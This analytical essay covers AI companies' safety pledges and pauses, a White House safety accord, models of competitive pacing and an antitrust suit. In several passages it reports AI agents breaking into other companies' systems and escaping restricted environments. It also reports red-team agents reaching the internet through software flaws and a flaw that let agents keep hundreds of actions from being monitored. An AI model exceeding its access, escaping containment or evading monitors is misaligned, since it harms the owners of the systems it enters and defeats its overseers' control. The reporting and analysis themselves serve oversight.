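Anthropic no longer had such a rule. It had withdrawn its main pause pledge in February, and the remaining clauses applied only if it was clearly ahead or if all its rivals were safe. It still paused some of its work, so a company evidently doesn't need a pledge to pause, although a pledge might have made Anthropic pause for longer or on weaker evidence.

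### Why they stopped

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. If its next model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a two-week delay would cost about $400 million and an 11-day delay about $300 million. The earlier option model valued the trust lost by breaking a pledge at $2 billion, so even a company that treated its pledge as an option would have accepted either delay. These pauses therefore don't show whether a company treats its pledge as a promise or an option. A six-month pause while a rival took the market would be much better evidence of a promise.

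A short pause may even have been the cheapest option. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a company that knew this and kept running them unchanged would have had a poor defence in a negligence suit. California's subpoena and lawsuit came after the August pause, so they can't have caused it, but any competent lawyer would have expected something like them.

OpenAI denied that it was only responding to the attack, saying it was tightening its standards more broadly as its models grew more capable (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That may be true, but the timing suggests the incidents mattered most. All three training pauses came within weeks of a company discovering that its models had accessed something they shouldn't have. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of conviction, because the failure occurred in internal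 tests and had no reported victim. But OpenAI also had a commercial motive in that case, since customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Karnofsky had expected policymakers to dismiss one company's pause as a false alarm as long as nobody could prove the danger. In the summer of 2026, real intrusions provided evidence of the danger, and the leaders of rival companies soon agreed publicly that the industry should slow down.

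OpenAI also began writing new rules during its second pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, but doesn't say who should require it. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework.

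Three days later OpenAI resumed training. It had first directed teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The work was serious and more thorough than anything the company's critics could have forced it to do in 11 days, but OpenAI chose the test itself and decided that it had passed.

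### What Anthropic undertook alone

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought large groups of runaway AI agents might be only six months away from seizing control of the internet, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The news agency ANI described his three-step plan, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and countries would cooperate.

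Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but the other steps depend on other people. Its scaling policy is also divided into commitments it makes alone and commitments that depend on others. Being evaluated is also much less of a burden than slowing down. An evaluator might cost a few million dollars a year and cause some embarrassment, while a company that halved its pace by itself could lose its place in the industry.

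Sam Altman said the same day that he agreed and OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", a statement that includes no commitment of his own.

OpenAI has let outside evaluators look at its internal systems. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published the results of a pilot review. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

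This review shows what outsiders can find, but it's weak evidence that OpenAI was keeping Altman's pledge. METR and Redwood did the review earlier in 2026, possibly before he made the pledge, and a pilot review is less than a permanent presence. To make such a pledge checkable, a company would have to name its evaluator, give a starting date, say which models and records the evaluator can see, and let the evaluator publish its findings, since rivals would otherwise learn nothing from the arrangement.

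### One page at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement described in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is one page long, and its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

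- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ensure that the model doesn't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

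None of the four layers concerns the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Of Amodei's three steps, the accord includes only outside scrutiny, and in a looser form. An auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord but would hardly count as embedded.

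The accord's wording is weaker than its title suggests. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, compares it with the agreements its author used to negotiate at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signers write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The article argues that a CFIUS lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a statement false. According to the article, "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

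By that reading, the companies have firmly promised only to hold meetings. But the critique omits a stronger sentence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the signers as saying that these controls and audits are critical whether or not the law requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" can only mean implementing the controls and audits. A company could reply that being "committed to" something may describe an attitude, as in being committed to getting fit, whereas the 2023 signers wrote that they "commit to" specific actions. Most readers wouldn't make such a fine distinction.

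Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have treated the accord as a commitment rather than a statement of belief. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces his post from the next day, which said that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" the controls, audits and reviews, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology. The post would count against Meta if the company ever argued that it had only stated a belief.

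Even as a promise, the accord leaves nearly everything to the companies. It sets no dates for the four layers, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. OpenAI could say that it already has a suitable committee, the Safety and Security Committee, which it promised two attorneys general it would keep. A critic could question that committee's independence, given the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. The accord's text wouldn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't define "independent".

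The first layer includes controls to "ensure" that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which is oddly strict wording. If it were a guarantee, the next escape would break it, and OpenAI's most recent escape had happened nine days before the signing. The companies presumably meant that the controls are intended to prevent escapes. Their lawyers are unlikely to have let them sign a guarantee they had just shown they couldn't keep.

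### Could the FTC enforce the accord?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that it could also have legal force. Because the companies made their commitments in public, the FTC could punish those that break them, which gives the government a way to enforce what is nominally self-regulation. Cato likes this arrangement because companies can choose their own auditors and adapt their controls without waiting for a licensing agency.

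The argument is sound within its limits, since the FTC needs only a misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable consumer. The signers could hardly claim that customers don't care whether the controls exist, because they wrote that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public".

A deception case is difficult because it is hard to find a false statement. If a company has no outside auditor a year after signing, it can say it is committed to having one and is still looking. If it has hired a small firm that spends two days a year on the work, it has a "partner" and can call its controls "robust". A case would be much easier if the company later wrote on its website that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls were working, when the auditor had reported the opposite. The accord makes such claims more likely, because companies will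 want to show that they've complied, and this may be its main contribution to enforcement.

Cato fears that officials could exploit the same vagueness to punish a company they dislike, and cites the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic. The document doesn't specify who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or which penalties the government may use. A definite promise would protect the company from the government as well as the public from the company. With a vague one, the public and the company both rely on the discretion of the FTC, whose members work under the president who signed the accord.

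The FTC would have no promise to enforce against a new developer that never signed. Cato suggests that courts might treat the accord as an industry standard, which could then apply to everyone through negligence law, but it expects that to take time.

### When rivals slow down without a contract

Amodei's second step, coordination between companies, raises a question that the accord does not address: whether two companies can both slow down when each fears being overtaken and neither can sue the other for speeding up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this question in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model of two companies that care only about profit.

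At every moment, each company chooses a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is racing. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed between zero and one, so a company that keeps racing will eventually get ahead of it. Whenever the more capable company's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls, though by less, with its rival's. If a company pauses, its existing models still pose a risk until safety knowledge catches up.

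This example uses invented numbers and the simplest version of the model, in which the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Racing raises a company's profit at a rate of 60% a year and its rival's racing lowers it at 40%, so when both race, their profits grow at 20% a year. Safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both companies keep level with it, which the paper calls pacing, their profits grow at 10% a year.

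Racing together thus adds 10 percentage points to each company's annual growth but risks disaster. If the disaster rate is below 10% a year, each company is better off in a race. The usual threat, that the other company will start racing too, is then not a punishment, and no other threat can hold them to steady pacing either.

At the other extreme, suppose the leader faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader drops to half speed, it gives up 30 points of growth a year (half of 60) but avoids the risk for as long as it stays ahead. If the disaster rate is above 30%, the leader does better by slowing for a while, even against this rival. A permanent race then can't be an equilibrium, where neither company gains by changing its strategy alone.

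When the disaster rate is between 10% and 30%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. At a rate of 20%, with future profits discounted at 30% a year, pacing is worth 5 times a company's current annual profit and racing only 3.3 times, so both companies would prefer to pace. But a company that expects its rival to race would only give up its lead by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, the race continues even though a leader that slowed down until its rival caught up would earn only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

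The threat of a future race sustains pacing without any court or contract. Each company keeps to the speed of safety as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. In the middle range, this threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races, and it deters the companies because both would lose by racing.

If the companies' capabilities are already ahead of safety, restraint requires them to stop altogether until safety catches up. Their profits don't grow during that time, and the risk remains. With the numbers above, they will wait only if catching up takes less than about 1.6 years; otherwise, both prefer to race. The model therefore predicts that restraint will break down when capabilities are furthest ahead of safety, which is when people outside the companies would most want it. Faster safety research helps by shortening the wait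 and making pacing less of a sacrifice.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model pledges, but their results suggest that a pledge could help companies coordinate in the middle range. Two companies that would both rather pace need a way to tell each other that they expect to, and a public statement can do that even though it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. The statement that fits the strategy is conditional: "I will slow down as long as you do." An unconditional promise to pace would be worse, because it would remove the threat that deters the rival from racing.

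Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company can race inside its laboratory for months before it releases anything, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lasting lead. The paper therefore adds a lag between building a model and releasing it, and finds that in the middle range pacing survives only if the lag is short. The closer companies are to preferring a race anyway, the shorter the lag must be. In the example, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 2.9 years if the disaster rate is 20% a year, but only about six months if the rate is 12%.

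Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. That makes Anthropic's pledge more useful than it first appears, because its unilateral step could make the conditional one possible. But the evaluator would have to share some information with rivals. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires that committee to pass on their findings.

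The real industry differs from this model in several ways. It has more than two serious competitors, some of them in China, and any of them could break an arrangement between the rest. Companies also disagree about the risk. In the example, a company that put the disaster rate at 5% would race even if its rival put it at 25% and sincerely wanted to pace. The model also assumes that a disaster ruins both companies. A company that expected to survive one, or expected only its rival to be blamed, would have less reason for restraint. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about harm to society.

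### Promises backed by punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* presents an earlier model that includes the missing enforcement. In this model, precautions cost a team money and slow it down in the race to develop AI. A team that skips them may lose everything in a disaster, and only that team bears the loss.

Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster. According to the model's formulas, if the chance of losing everything is above 78%, teams play safe without being told. Below 33%, taking the risk is better for everybody, and punishing it would only slow useful work. In between, everyone would be better off if all teams played safe, but careless teams do better individually and others copy them.

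An agreement to play safe takes effect only if both teams accept it, and a team that breaks it is penalized with a loss of speed. If the other team imposes the penalty, it loses some speed too. A team that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment. In the middle range, these agreements produced more safety than punishment alone.

This supports conditional promises with a penalty attached, but the penalty is hard to reproduce outside the model. The model includes teams that sign and cheat, as well as teams that keep their word but leave punishment to others. It's unclear how OpenAI could lawfully slow Anthropic down for breaking an agreement. It could refuse to share safety research, but that would hurt safety. It could also persuade a chip supplier to put Anthropic at the back of the queue, but that would probably lead to legal action.

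### A lawsuit over slowing down together

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies violated antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make a subscription worth less than if the companies kept competing.

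The alleged agreement consists mostly of public statements. The plaintiffs say it largely took shape on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also cite a July statement by senior employees at several laboratories, who described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

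The plaintiffs object to what they call substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs would first have to prove an agreement. Federal antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough, even if each takes the others' actions into account. Three executives praising an essay looks more like a shared opinion than a deal, especially since none of them named a speed, a date or a model. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. OpenAI released Astra nine days before the essay,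 and its pause later that month has an obvious separate cause.

If the companies did make a real agreement, though, safety might be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. An AI company could argue that an uncontrolled model is far more dangerous than a badly designed bridge, but its reasoning would be much the same as the engineers'. The law does allow some cooperation on safety standards, so a shared test for dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast companies may improve their models.

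Successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their damages. If a court found that an agreement had cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, their losses would total $120 million and they could collect $360 million. That wouldn't ruin these companies, but it's an odd penalty to risk for agreeing to be careful.

In September, the case was still at its first stage. The court had not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers or ruled on whether the executives' statements could amount to an agreement.

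The suit turns an apparent advantage of promises between rivals into a legal risk. A contract between two developers has the consideration that a public pledge lacks, but a court won't enforce it if it breaks antitrust law. Specifying speeds, dates and penalties lets each company rely more on the others' promises, but it also strengthens the case against all of them. "Dario is right" carries little legal risk because it promises nothing. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep even a sincere executive's statements vague, so vagueness is weak evidence of insincerity.

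The kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe is easier to defend because each company sets its own speed after watching the other. The risk comes from the companies talking to each other to get started. If independent evaluators published their findings, companies could respond to each other's progress with less need to discuss it.

Amodei anticipated this problem, writing in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it needn't take part in them. The president's signature doesn't make the accord such a waiver. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval by officials doesn't exempt competitors from antitrust law, and only Congress can create a lasting exemption. The six companies have promised to meet regularly and set standards together, but their lawyers will want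 to keep any talk of slowing down off the agenda.
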